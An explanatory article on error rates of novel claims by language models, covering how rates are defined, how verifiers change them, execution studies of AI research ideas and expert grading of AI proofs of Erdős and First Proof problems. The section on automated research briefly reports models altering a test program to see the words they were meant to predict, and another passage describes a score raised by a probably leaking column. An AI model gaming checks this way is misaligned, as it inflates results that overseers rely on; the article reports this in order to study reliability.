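# How often surprising or novel claims made by language models are wrong

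## What does an error rate for novel claims count?

A large language model is a computer program that learns to predict the next word from a very large amount of text and can then answer questions, write software and work through long arguments. People first used these models mostly to retrieve or rephrase existing knowledge, but by 2026 they were also using them to look for new knowledge. Models propose research ideas, write proofs for unsolved mathematical problems, suggest molecules that might treat a disease, offer diagnoses the treating doctor had not considered and point to mistakes in published papers. Some of these claims turn out to be right and many do not. The prose is equally fluent either way, so to decide how far to trust a claim, readers need to know how often claims of its kind are wrong.

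The base rate is the share of claims of a given kind that are wrong, which is the chance that a claim is wrong if we know only what kind it is. Researchers estimate it by having experts grade a model's output or by running the proposed experiment. Their percentages are hard to compare, partly because the models and problems differ and partly because the percentages count different things. For example, "75% wrong" and "15% solved" can both describe the same model on the same problems.

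### Surprising claims and novel claims

A claim is surprising if informed people would have thought it unlikely, or if it contradicts an expert's judgment or an accepted answer. A claim is novel if whoever makes it presents it as absent from the literature, even if it has appeared there before.

Psychologists and computer scientists also distinguish novelty from surprise. *Novelty or Surprise?* (Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre, 2013), a review of how both fields use the words, ties novelty to memory and surprise to prediction. An observation is novel if a search of memory finds no match for it, and surprising if it differs from what the observer expected. It can therefore be surprising without being novel, as when a driver who believes she has just unlocked her car finds the door locked. *Novelty is not surprise*, a paper on human decision-making, makes the same distinction mathematically.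 Its measure of novelty depends on how rarely a situation has occurred, regardless of what anyone expected, while its measure of surprise depends on how improbable the situation was under the observer's model of the world.

Whether something can be novel without being surprising is more contentious. Barto and colleagues think that surprise often, and perhaps always, accompanies novelty, because an animal that is constantly predicting something cannot have predicted a thing it has never met. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017), a paper on search algorithms, describes a card game in which novelty brings little surprise. A player turns over cards one at a time and guesses what comes next. After a long run of cards she has not seen before, she expects another new one, so she is hardly surprised when it appears. She would be surprised by a repeated card, even though it is familiar.

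Scientific claims are more like the card game. If a model predicts the melting point of a compound that no one has ever made, and all the compound's chemical relatives melt within a few degrees of that value, the prediction is novel but would not surprise a chemist. If a model attributes a patient's dry cough to her blood-pressure tablets, the claim may surprise a doctor who was thinking of asthma, but it isn't novel, because textbooks list cough as a side effect of one common class of those drugs.

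The distinction between surprising claims and claims that are merely absent from the literature matters for error rates, because calling a claim surprising already implies an estimate of how likely it is to be true. If experts give each of a set of claims a 5% chance of being true, and their estimates are accurate, then about 95% of those claims are wrong, whoever made them. Absence from the literature doesn't provide such an estimate, since a result may be missing because it is false, because it is hard, or because nobody thought it worth writing down.

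### Four ways to fail

The plainest kind of error is a false claim, such as a proof with a gap that nobody can repair or a prediction that a molecule will bind to a target when it does not. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) sorted a model's answers to open mathematical problems and labelled those with errors of this kind "fundamentally flawed". A false statement that a model presents as fact is also called a hallucination, though people use that word more for invented facts and references than for failed proofs.

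A claim can also be true but answer a different question from the one intended. Feng and colleagues call an answer technically correct if it is true of the problem as literally worded, and meaningfully correct if it is true of the problem as its author intended it. Problem 728 in a collection of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős asks, roughly, for whole numbers a, b and n such that a!b! divides n!(a+b−n)!, where a! is the product of all whole numbers up to a, and a+b must exceed n by more than a fixed multiple of log n. According to *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a paper on a benchmark of unsolved problems in computer-readable form, the source text omitted two conditions, one of which stops a+b from exceeding n by much more than that. Without this upper limit, setting a = b = n for a large n gives a trivial solution, because both expressions equal n!·n!. A model that gives this answer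 has not solved the problem Erdős intended, even though the error is in the text.

Some claims are rediscoveries, correct results that someone presents as new although they were already in the literature. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) recounts that Erdős Problem 397 was considered open until it turned out to be a question from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Whether a rediscovery counts as an error depends on what the reader wanted, since a journal editor will care that the result isn't new but an engineer who needs the theorem may not.

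Finally, a claim can be true and new but still not work or not matter. A theorem may follow in two lines from a known one. A new training method may improve a program too little to justify its cost. Research ideas mostly fail this way, since an idea is neither true nor false until someone claims that it will work. Testing that claim requires an execution study, in which people (or other programs) carry out the proposed ideas and judge the results.

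### Wrong out of what?

Studies in this field mostly use two rates. The claim error rate is the number of wrong claims divided by the number of gradable claims the model made. The success rate is the number of correct results divided by the number of problems attempted, including those the model didn't answer.

Suppose a team gives a model 100 open problems. The model abstains, or declines to give an answer, on 40 of them. It answers the other 60, and experts find 15 answers right and 45 wrong. The claim error rate is 45/60, or 75%, and the success rate is 15/100, or 15%. The claim error rate helps someone decide whether to believe one of the answers, while the success rate helps someone decide whether the model is worth running on a new list of problems. Converting one rate to the other requires the share of problems that the model answered, which *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of research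 on abstention, calls coverage. If graders can judge every answer, the success rate equals coverage multiplied by the share of answers that are right: 0.60 × 0.25 = 0.15.

A model can solve more problems and still be wrong more often when it answers. Suppose the team now forces the model to guess on the 40 problems it had skipped, and 5 of the guesses are right. The success rate rises from 15% to 20%, but the claim error rate also rises, from 75% to 80%. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) make this their central complaint about how developers score models. If only right answers earn points, a guess can never score worse than an abstention. If a wrong answer loses L points and a right one earns 1, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds L/(1+L). That threshold is one half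 for L = 1 and three quarters for L = 3. A model's claim error rate therefore depends partly on how readily it answers, and a change of instructions can shift the rate while the model's knowledge stays the same.

"Hallucination rate" needs particular care, because authors attach the phrase to different fractions. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of models' factual knowledge, removes abstentions from the denominator in one of its two hallucination rates, much as the claim error rate does. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, another test of factual knowledge, divide wrong answers by everything that was not fully correct, so that abstentions and partly correct answers both stay in the denominator. Kalai and colleagues, in one of their charts, use the phrase for incorrect responses over a whole set of questions. The invented 100 problems, with the 40 abstentions left as abstentions,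 come out like this:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success rate | 15 / 100 | 15% |
| Claim error rate | 45 / 60 | 75% |
| Hallucination rate as in Jackson and colleagues | 45 / (45 + 40) | 53% |
| Hallucination rate as in Kalai and colleagues | 45 / 100 | 45% |

Answers that nobody can grade also make the error rate uncertain. If the experts can grade only 50 of the 60 answers, and find 15 right and 35 wrong, the claim error rate is 70%. If they had graded all 60, the rate could have been anywhere from 58%, if the other ten were all right, to 75%, if they were all wrong.

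The number of answers counted as right also depends on which kinds of failure graders look for, so graders can report different error rates without any of them making a mistake. Suppose that 15 of the 60 claims are logically correct, but 5 of those answer a misread question, 4 are rediscoveries and 3 are trivial, leaving 3 that are right, new and worth having. Graders who check only the logic will report that 75% of the claims failed. Those who also require an answer to the intended question will report 83%, and those who further require the answer to be new and nontrivial will report 95%.

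### What a check does to the rate

Few systems show people everything they produce. A raw candidate is a model output that has not yet been checked. A verifier accepts or rejects candidates, and may be a program that runs tests, a proof checker, a second model, or a person. The claim error rate can be far lower among accepted candidates than among raw ones, and published figures may describe either rate.

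Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, connects the two. Let p be the share of raw candidates that are right, s the probability that the check passes a right candidate, and f the probability that it passes a wrong one. Then

share right among passed claims = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

With p = 0.1, s = 0.9 and f = 0.2, 1,000 raw candidates would include 100 right ones and 900 wrong ones. The check passes 90 of the right ones and 180 of the wrong ones, so two thirds of the 270 it passes are wrong. This happens even though the check catches four out of five errors, because wrong candidates outnumber right ones nine to one before the check.

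The arithmetic is easier to remember as odds. *Odds Law* (2026), a theoretical paper on reliable problem-solving, states that a check multiplies a candidate's odds of being correct by s/f. Here the odds start at 1 to 9, the multiplier is 4.5, and the odds end at 1 to 2. One pass through the check can't raise the odds by more than that factor, however capable the model that wrote the candidate. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) instead measures verifier gain, the share of correct candidates after the check minus the share before it. In the example, the gain is about 23 percentage points.

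How much a given check is worth depends heavily on the starting share. With s held at 0.9, the share right among passed claims is:

| Share right among raw candidates | f = 0.2 | f = 0.02 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 82% | 98% |
| 10% | 33% | 83% |
| 1% | 4% | 31% |

*NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) presents a mathematical model of automated discovery in which systems tend to end up in the bottom row of this table. A system finds the easy results first, so new valid results become rarer, and a verifier with a fixed f eventually accepts invalid results faster than valid ones. With s = 0.9 and f = 0.2, this happens once fewer than about 18% of candidates are right. The result is derived from the model, not measured in any laboratory, and it holds only if invalid candidates do not become rarer too and the verifier does not improve.

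The same reasoning had already caused controversy in medicine. In *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, John Ioannidis treated a statistical test as the check, with the study's power (its chance of detecting a real effect) as s and the significance threshold as f. If one in ten tested hypotheses is true, power is 80% and the threshold is 5%, then 64% of positive findings are true. If one in a hundred is true, the figure drops to 14%. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* notes that critics found Ioannidis's assumptions too pessimistic. The formula is hard to dispute, so the disagreement is about its inputs, of which p is the hardest to know.

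A second check with the same s and f would multiply the odds by 4.5 again and raise the share right from 33% to 69%, provided its errors were independent of the first check's. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, make this case for replication, the repeat of a study by other researchers. But *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) points out that repeated verdicts by one verifier on the same candidate are not independent, and a verifier that misses a flaw once will often miss it again. The formula in *Odds Law* also assumes that the verifier's errors are unrelated to the generator's, which is doubtful when a closely related model grades the answer.

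Generating more candidates doesn't help much either. Suppose a system draws candidates, submits one of those that pass, and abstains if none does. With the numbers above, its success rate is 9% with one candidate, 26% with five and 32% with ten. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* derives the limit of this rate, which it calls the precision ceiling. Here the limit is the same one third as before. Extra candidates reduce abstentions but leave the claim error rate of the submitted answers at two thirds.

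The value of f also varies by kind of failure. A formal proof checker, software that verifies every logical step, has an f close to zero for false proofs. But it accepts a correct proof of a misread problem, or of a theorem from an old paper, as readily as any other correct proof. For those failures s and f are practically equal, so the multiplier is 1 and the check changes nothing. Feng and colleagues make the same point about formal verification, which is why they want an expert to read even a machine-checked result.

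Expert grading is slow, so many studies of novel claims cover fewer than 50 items, and each percentage they report needs a 95% confidence interval. This is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of 100 repetitions. If 15 of 20 claims are wrong, for example, the range is about 53% to 89%. The usual textbook formula makes the range too narrow in samples this small and gives it zero width when the observed error rate is 0% or 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) therefore recommends the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. After no errors in 20 claims, either interval still allows a true error rate of up to about 16%. These intervals account only for chance variation, not for selection effects, which are distortions from how cases came to be attempted, checked or reported.

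## Do research ideas rated as novel work when they are carried out?

Carrying out a research idea can take months, so evaluators have mostly asked experts to score written proposals instead. The first large comparison of model and human ideas was *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), which recruited 104 researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language. These researchers rated a model's ideas as more novel than those of their colleagues.

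Of the 104 participants, 49 wrote one idea each and 79 reviewed ideas; 24 did both. Every idea had to propose a new way of prompting a language model (wording or sequencing its instructions), because such projects need little computing hardware. The ideas fell under seven topics, such as bias, coding and factual accuracy, and the AI ideas had the same mix of topics as the human ones.

The AI ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model. For each topic, a program retrieved up to 120 papers, and the model then wrote 4,000 short seed ideas. Most repeated one another, and a similarity filter left only about 5%, or some 200 per topic. The model ranked these by comparing them in pairs over five rounds. In a trial on real conference submissions, it had picked the accepted paper over the rejected one 71.4% of the time. The only AI ideas reviewers saw were 49 from the top of the model's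 ranking and 49 that the paper's first author chose by hand from the model's output, with 17 ideas in both sets. They reviewed these alongside 49 human ideas. Before the review, a model rewrote all the proposals in one style. In a small test, experts did no better than chance at telling the restyled AI ideas from the human ones.

The reviewers wrote 298 blind reviews with scores from 1 to 10. The AI ideas' lead on novelty was statistically significant (p < 0.05) in Welch's t-tests, which compare two averages without assuming equally spread scores. It remained significant after a correction for running several tests. The AI ideas scored slightly lower on feasibility, but the study was too small to establish that difference. A high novelty score means only that reviewers did not recognise the idea, and the model could still have taken it from an earlier paper.

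### Forty-three ideas put to the test

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) paid researchers to carry out ideas from the same study. Each participant named preferred topics and received a random idea on one of them, without learning whether a person or a model had written it. Forty-three people finished, 24 with AI ideas and 19 with human ones. They had three months, spent 103 hours on average, and handed in their code and a short paper. Fifty-eight expert reviewers, who also did not know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews, four or five per project.

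The table gives the average scores of these 43 ideas before and after execution. The last column gives the p-value for the difference between the drops in the AI and human ideas' scores, corrected for testing four measures. A small p-value means that a difference this large would rarely arise by chance if there were no true difference between the groups' drops.

| Score (1–10) | AI before | AI after | Human before | Human after | p, difference in drops |
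| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 | 0.025 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 | 0.001 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 | 0.003 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 | 0.004 |

The AI ideas scored significantly higher than the human ideas on all four measures before the ideas were carried out, but lower on all four afterwards. Reviewers had expected the AI ideas to be clearly more effective, and the experiments did not confirm this.

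It is less clear that the AI ideas ended up worse than the human ideas. If each idea counts as one data point, none of the four differences in final scores is significant, with p-values from 0.175 to 0.586. Counting each of the 181 reviews separately puts human ideas significantly ahead on excitement, effectiveness and overall quality, though still not on novelty. The first analysis is safer because several reviews of one project are not independent evidence about AI ideas in general. The human ideas also scored low, with a final overall average of 3.97 out of 10.

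For individual ideas, scores before execution were also only weakly correlated with scores afterward on most measures, and for the excitement of AI ideas the correlation was moderately negative. Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, found a similar problem. They paired 26 ideas that researchers had carried out with rewritten versions that nobody had tested. A judge given only the text rated the untested version higher in 10 of the 26 pairs, and access to a literature search did not prevent this.

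### Other explanations for the drop

The participants may have spoiled the AI ideas while carrying them out. The rules let them change experimental details but not the proposed method, and the team checked each request. On average they made 3.1 changes to an AI idea and 2.9 to a human one, mostly to datasets, metrics, models and prompts. The one systematic difference was that six AI ideas had called for human judges, such as native speakers of several languages, and the participants used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. In at least one case, reviewers had liked the idea partly because of the planned human study and later criticised the project for lacking it. But when Si and colleagues removed all six ideas from the analysis, the scores for AI ideas still fell significantly more than those for human ideas.

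The people carrying out AI ideas also spent less time on them, an average of 94 hours compared with 113 for human ideas. This doesn't seem to have made their work visibly worse, since reviewers gave both groups the same average score for code quality (3.58 out of 5) and nearly the same score for faithfulness to the original idea.

Reviewers were stricter after the ideas were carried out. Beforehand, some had scored ideas on the assumption that the method would work. Once they had results, almost all of them discussed performance, and many noticed missing baselines (existing methods to compare the new one against), weak metrics or heavy computing requirements. One AI idea, a prompting method called "Empathetic Cascading Networks", was hardly better than asking the model to be empathetic. A general rise in standards should have lowered scores for both groups, but human ideas lost 0.63 points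 on the overall score and practically nothing on the other three measures. Stricter reviewing may well have exposed more existing flaws in the AI ideas than in the human ones.

The execution study largely avoids regression to the mean because nobody picked ideas for their review scores. When a team selects the highest-scoring ideas, some of those scores are high by luck, so a second round of reviews will be lower on average even if the ideas haven't changed. In this study, the AI ideas were chosen by the model's own ranking or by the first author before any reviewer saw them, and participants then received ideas at random within their topics. Luck could still have favoured the 24 AI ideas in the first round, but the p-values in the table already allow for that.

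Attrition is harder to dismiss as a source of bias. Of the 66 people who started, 23 did not finish. One stopped because the idea was too vague to carry out, and the other 22 gave personal reasons. If some of those 22 actually quit because their idea seemed hopeless, the finished projects would look better than the full set.

The fall in novelty ratings is odd, because running an experiment cannot change whether someone has had the idea before. Reviewers' novelty ratings probably also reflect other impressions, such as how promising the method seems. The kind of idea that models favour may also contribute. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, gave nine models the titles and abstracts of prior work behind 11,683 published papers and asked for a new idea each time. Between 47% and 64% of the models' ideas started from a missing link between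 existing lines of work, compared with 12% of the ideas in the published papers. An untried combination is easy to describe as new, and reviewers may see how little it adds only once it has been carried out. This explanation is a guess, since Chen and colleagues carried out none of the ideas.

All the ideas in the execution study concerned prompting, and all its AI ideas came from a 2024 model. Reanalysis cannot fix either limit. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), which tested newer models, reviewers still rated the written proposals of AI agents 11 points below human papers overall. For quality of execution, the gap was 8 points for proposals that resembled research people had done and 15 points for proposals with no human counterpart. The reviewers flagged 86% of the AI proposals and 39% of the human papers as AI-generated, so their suspicions may have affected the ratings.

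### The share of ideas that fail

Average scores don't show how often ideas fail. An average effectiveness of 4.13 could come from 24 mediocre projects, or from a few good ones among many ineffective ones. Calculating a claim error rate requires a criterion for success, which is usually whether the idea beats an existing baseline.

Early figures for how often generated ideas work were rough. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) reports generating about ten ideas per paper to obtain one that worked, using a system that tries to improve on a given paper. That ratio reflects the procedure as much as the quality of the ideas, because human reviewers rejected some ideas before testing and the team wanted only one success. The report also cites a larger project in which about 5,000 generated ideas yielded 21 "genuine scientific innovations", or 0.4%. That rate uses a much stricter standard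 than beating a baseline, and it is a share of all ideas generated, whether or not they were tested.

Automation has since made it possible to carry out hundreds of ideas. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) replaced the human participants with software that turns a written idea into code and runs it. One task was to improve the training of a small language model from scratch, scored by the model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors. The other was to improve GRPO, a standard method for teaching an existing model to solve mathematical problems, scored by the percentage solved.

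The best ideas beat the baselines comfortably, but average results were usually worse than the baselines. Among 50 ideas from Claude 4.5 Sonnet for the mathematics task, the best reached 60.4% against a baseline of 48.0%, and a search that fed results back to the model later raised this to 69.4%. The team averaged the results over the whole search, separately for each of three models and for two kinds of idea (changes to existing settings and changes that needed new code). Five of the six averages on the mathematics task were below the baseline, although the models had been learning from earlier results. On the other task, four of the six were worse than the baseline.

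Ideas that needed new code did much worse on average in the training task than ideas that changed settings. Their average loss ranged from 3.42 to 3.89, compared with 3.25 to 3.33 for changes to settings and a baseline of 3.255. They still produced the best single result for two of the three models and tied for the third. But a few ideas that ruin the training can make an average much worse, so these averages do not measure the share of ideas that failed.

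Some failures in such experiments are caused by the software that carries out the idea. On the mathematics task, 84% of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's ideas ran to completion when Sonnet implemented them itself, but only 42% did when OpenAI's GPT-5 implemented them. Some successes are also false. During early development, models several times changed the program to give it access to the words it was supposed to predict, and the team had to rebuild the test to prevent this.

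The team also trained a smaller model, Qwen3-30B, to propose ideas that score well. Training raised the average score of its ideas but not the best score. Two simple changes that reliably worked accounted for 51 of the 128 ideas in a batch at the start and 119 by the end. A system can therefore lower its failure rate by proposing safer ideas, but this does little to produce discoveries.

The clearest failure rates for current models come from *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026). Three models proposed changes to working programs for eight old Kaggle data-science competitions, then made them. The team asked for improvements in half of the cases, or 48 ideas per model. The intervals below are 95% Wilson intervals calculated from those numbers, and are probably somewhat too narrow because some ideas built on earlier ones.

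| Model | Improved the score | Did not improve it | 95% interval for failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 88% | 12% | 6–25% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62% | 38% | 25–52% |
| Kimi K3 | 52% | 48% | 34–62% |

For the other half of the ideas, the team asked for plausible changes that would make the score worse. Of these, 15% from Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra and 27% from Kimi K3 improved it, so a fair number of improvements happen by accident. The team also ran each idea only once, and many changed the score so little that a different split of the data might have reversed the result. The software that carried out an idea mattered much less here than in the January study. When Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 each implemented the same 66 ideas, 58 gave nearly the same result.

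These rates are for routine engineering ideas, applied to programs that started near the middle of the leaderboard and so had plenty of room to improve. For example, Fable 5.1 suggested adding each taxi journey's distance from the airports to a program that predicts fares. One of its biggest gains came in a contest about requests for free pizza, where it added a column marking whether the giver's username was known. The column's name suggests that it may reveal which requests succeeded. If so, the idea raised the score without being a meaningful way to predict generosity.

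Models also cannot screen out all their bad ideas in advance. Bansal and colleagues showed five models an idea, the existing program and the new code, and asked them to predict whether the score would rise or fall. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was right 82% of the time, which is accurate enough to help decide what to run first.

Success rates are lower on harder tasks, even when a model can make many attempts. *RSI-Forge* (2026) turns research papers into test environments in which an agent, a model that can use tools and work through many steps by itself, tries to beat a reproduction of the paper's method. At least one session beat the reproduction in 68 of 120 environments. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 65, Claude Opus 5 in 63, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 in 24. Because one successful session is enough for an environment to count, the share of individual attempts or ideas that failed must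 be at least as high as these totals suggest. Success also depended a lot on how good the original method was. The median baseline score, on a normalised scale, was 0.76 where every model failed and 0.46 where at least one succeeded.

A model can do well on research tasks without novel ideas. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) had models design experiments on eight unpublished machine-learning problems while a separate, fixed agent wrote the code. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed on average less than half the computing time of the best human expert on each task to reach the same score (a ratio of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37). Another model then classified 540 of the submitted solutions by originality and judged that many combined or modified known techniques, but none contained a component new to the literature. A search through about 1,600 further experiments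 from the most successful runs also found none. The human experts did not invent anything by this standard either, so the tasks may not require it. Strong results on such tasks provide almost no evidence about how often truly unfamiliar ideas work.

Jaffe and Sherburn also noticed that Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed (the number that fixes the program's random choices). This made it harder to tell a real improvement from luck, which could produce false successes. The strongest human experts first measured how much results varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any gain smaller than that variation.

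### Open questions without a score to beat

Besides beating baselines, researchers have to decide which hypotheses to test and what would count as evidence. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI agent could do this, using what they call shadow evaluations. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave them to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect changes in the kind of data given to a model that works on tables. For each question, the agent had six days and $3,000 of model use, plus computing time for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded its work.

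They rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agent's originality score was higher than its quality score for both papers (3 versus 2 for the first and 2 versus 1 for the second, on scales of 1 to 4). This is similar to the pattern in the execution study, but two papers are far too few to support a firm conclusion.

Both authors found the agent's first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. But the agent tested them on small sets of synthetic or hand-picked data, gave up on the ambitious ones within hours and wrote up the negative results as findings. In the second paper, it tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they did not work, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this "a huge leap". A check on whether the experiments ran properly would have missed this error, because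 it is in the conclusion. The agent's instructions also required it to produce a paper, so it could not abstain, and Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that this may have pushed it towards a negative claim.

The agent's built-in reviewer, a second instance with a conference review form, never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. In the formula for checks, this means f, the share of bad papers accepted, was low for these drafts. But nobody can estimate s, the share of good papers accepted, because the reviewer was given no good papers. A reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate. One outside AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and the agent gave its verdict too much weight.

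Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software, and saw many of the same failures. The new agent found a real dataset with the kind of change it was meant to detect, but it spent its money in just over two days and again made no novel contribution. Ahmed and colleagues are using a similar design in a concurrent project in the natural sciences, in which experts compare agents' papers with published originals.

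The design's main weakness is that the graders knew an AI had written the papers and had already answered the questions in their own way. Some of the lead researchers also disclose that they are publicly sceptical of claims that AI will soon improve itself without people. The team has released the reviews so that others can judge. It could not test Anthropic's strongest model at the time, because the company had deliberately limited that model's abilities in AI research. Two rejections out of two are compatible, by the Wilson interval, with a true rejection rate as low as 34%.

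## How often are AI proofs of research problems wrong when experts grade them?

Experts can usually agree about whether a proof is complete, even though they may disagree about whether a research paper deserves acceptance. Mathematics has therefore produced some of the clearest counts of wrong AI claims. An early count came from Aletheia, a research agent that Google DeepMind built on its Gemini Deep Think model. Over eight days in December 2025, Aletheia attempted 700 problems by Paul Erdős that an online database listed as open. Feng and colleagues prominently reported the failures as well as the successes, on the advice of the mathematician Terence Tao. They complain that evidence for AI "accelerating science" often leaves out failures and the time people spend checking them.

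### From 700 problems to 13 answers

| Stage | Number left | Share of the 700 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Problems attempted | 700 | 100% |
| Answers kept by Aletheia's own verifier | 212 | 30% |
| Answers that people could grade | 200 | 29% |
| Technically correct | 63 | 9% |
| Meaningfully correct | 13 | 1.9% |

The verifier, part of Aletheia, judged proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose and kept 212 answers as potentially correct. Human graders marked 12 of these as ambiguous, for example because the question was open-ended, and reached a verdict on the other 200. They found 137 fundamentally flawed, a claim error rate of 68.5% (95% interval 62–75%). The rate would be 65% if all 12 ambiguous answers were right and 70% if all were wrong. If an answer must also address the question Erdős meant to ask, 187 of the 200 failed, or 93.5% (89–96%).

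These error rates all apply to proofs that had already passed a check. Nobody graded what Aletheia produced for the other 488 problems, so the error rate among its unfiltered candidates and the number of correct proofs the verifier rejected are unknown.

The human grading was also uneven. Most of the first graders did not specialise in the problem's field, and the team asked them to narrow the pool quickly, even if that made their judgments less reliable. They passed 27 candidates to a smaller group of experts to vet carefully. Some correct proofs may therefore be among the 137.

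Most of the 50 answers that were technically but not meaningfully correct came from ambiguous terms. For example, number theorists use "convolution" for two ways of combining sequences, an additive kind that concerns pairs of numbers with a given sum and a Dirichlet kind that concerns pairs with a given product. For the primes and the number 6, the additive kind finds one pair (3 + 3), while the Dirichlet kind finds two (2 × 3 and 3 × 2). A true theorem about sums may therefore not answer a question about products. The database explains which meaning it uses, but the team had not given Aletheia those explanations, and its answers often used the other meaning. This often made the problem trivial.

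In other cases the error was in the database or in Erdős's own writings. Aletheia correctly solved a non-trivial version of Problem 75, but outside experts then noticed that it was not the intended problem. The database had accurately copied the wording from a 1995 paper in which Erdős misstated his own question.

A user who supplied the missing definitions could probably have avoided many of these 50 failures. The 137 flawed proofs are harder to blame on the wording. Feng and colleagues spent more effort establishing what a problem meant and whether someone had already solved it than checking the mathematics. The number of meaningfully correct answers was substantially higher before they looked for existing solutions, and only five of the final 13 seemed new. They also think the right expert could easily have answered any of the questions Aletheia settled. The success rate of just under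 2% therefore mostly measures how many easy problems were left on the list.

### Problems with unpublished solutions

A model that fails on an unsolved problem has not necessarily reasoned badly, because the problem may be false, badly stated or far beyond current methods. First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, uses problems that its contributors have solved but not published, so each has a known proof of a few pages that a model can't look up.

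The first batch, in February 2026, was an informal trial. The organisers posted ten problems online and gave anyone a week to work on them, but did not grade the results. According to Harvard FAS, the AI systems together solved at least six of the ten. But some answers were nearly impossible to check, and it was sometimes hard to tell how much of the work mathematicians had done.

Companies also selected the answers they presented. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* explains that people picked the best of a few attempts for some problems. Google DeepMind allowed no human help in generating its proofs, but its team ran two agents and used its own expertise to choose a preferred answer to each problem, according to *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (2026). An error rate based only on chosen answers omits any wrong answers that were discarded. The organisers' own trial of publicly available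 models, including GPT-5.2 Pro, had much worse results. The models confidently offered proofs of all ten problems, but only two were correct, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*.

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the second batch, a proper benchmark of ten problems from fields including probability, geometry and the theory of computation. Each problem had a human proof of at most eight pages, which another expert had refereed. Contributors first tried their problems on several strong models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, with a 30-minute limit. The organisers dropped two candidates whose answers followed quickly from published work, and the models solved none of the remaining ten. This screening removed some of the easier problems, which tends to raise the failure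 rate.

To rule out human help, the organisers ran all four systems themselves between 28 May and 1 June. Each system had 24 hours and one attempt at each problem. One system was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, given a single prompt. The other three were harnesses, programs that call one or more models many times on the same problem. ETH Zurich and Aarhus University built ProofCouncil, and teams at UCLA and Princeton built the other two.

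The systems returned 39 answers. Two or three specialists refereed each one without knowing which system had written it, and the editors combined their reports into one of four verdicts. A proof was essentially flawless if it had only stylistic problems, and needed minor revisions if its errors were so easy to fix that nobody would have to review the corrections. It needed major revisions if it had a flaw that would take significant work to fix, and was rejected if referees could not clearly save its strategy. The first two verdicts counted as a pass. A comprehensible, correct proof could not be graded below minor revisions for bad writing or missing references alone.

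| System (main model) | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Failed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProofCouncil (GPT-5.5 Pro) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 of 9 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness (GPT-5.5 Pro) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 of 10 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro alone | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 of 10 |
| Princeton Momus (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 9 of 10 |

Overall, 22 of the 39 answers (56%) failed. Excluding Momus, 13 of 29 (45%) failed. Momus's developers report that timeouts or a similar software fault corrupted at least four of its calls to the model.

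ProofCouncil answered only nine of the ten problems because errors in OpenAI's service stopped it from returning anything on Problem 6. In their June verdicts, the editors passed six of its answers. They thought it plausible that ProofCouncil would have solved Problem 6 too, since ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, on which it relies, did so without help. The missing answer probably explains why other accounts give a different total. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* credits the best system with "six or seven" of the ten, and a later press release from the organisers implies seven.

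Four of the 22 failures were openly incomplete answers rather than false claims. ProofCouncil's answer to Problem 4 included a clear statement that it did not prove the main result, one answer from the UCLA harness had an acknowledged gap, and two from Momus were presented as partial. If we treat these four as abstentions, the claim error rate is 18 of 35, or 51%.

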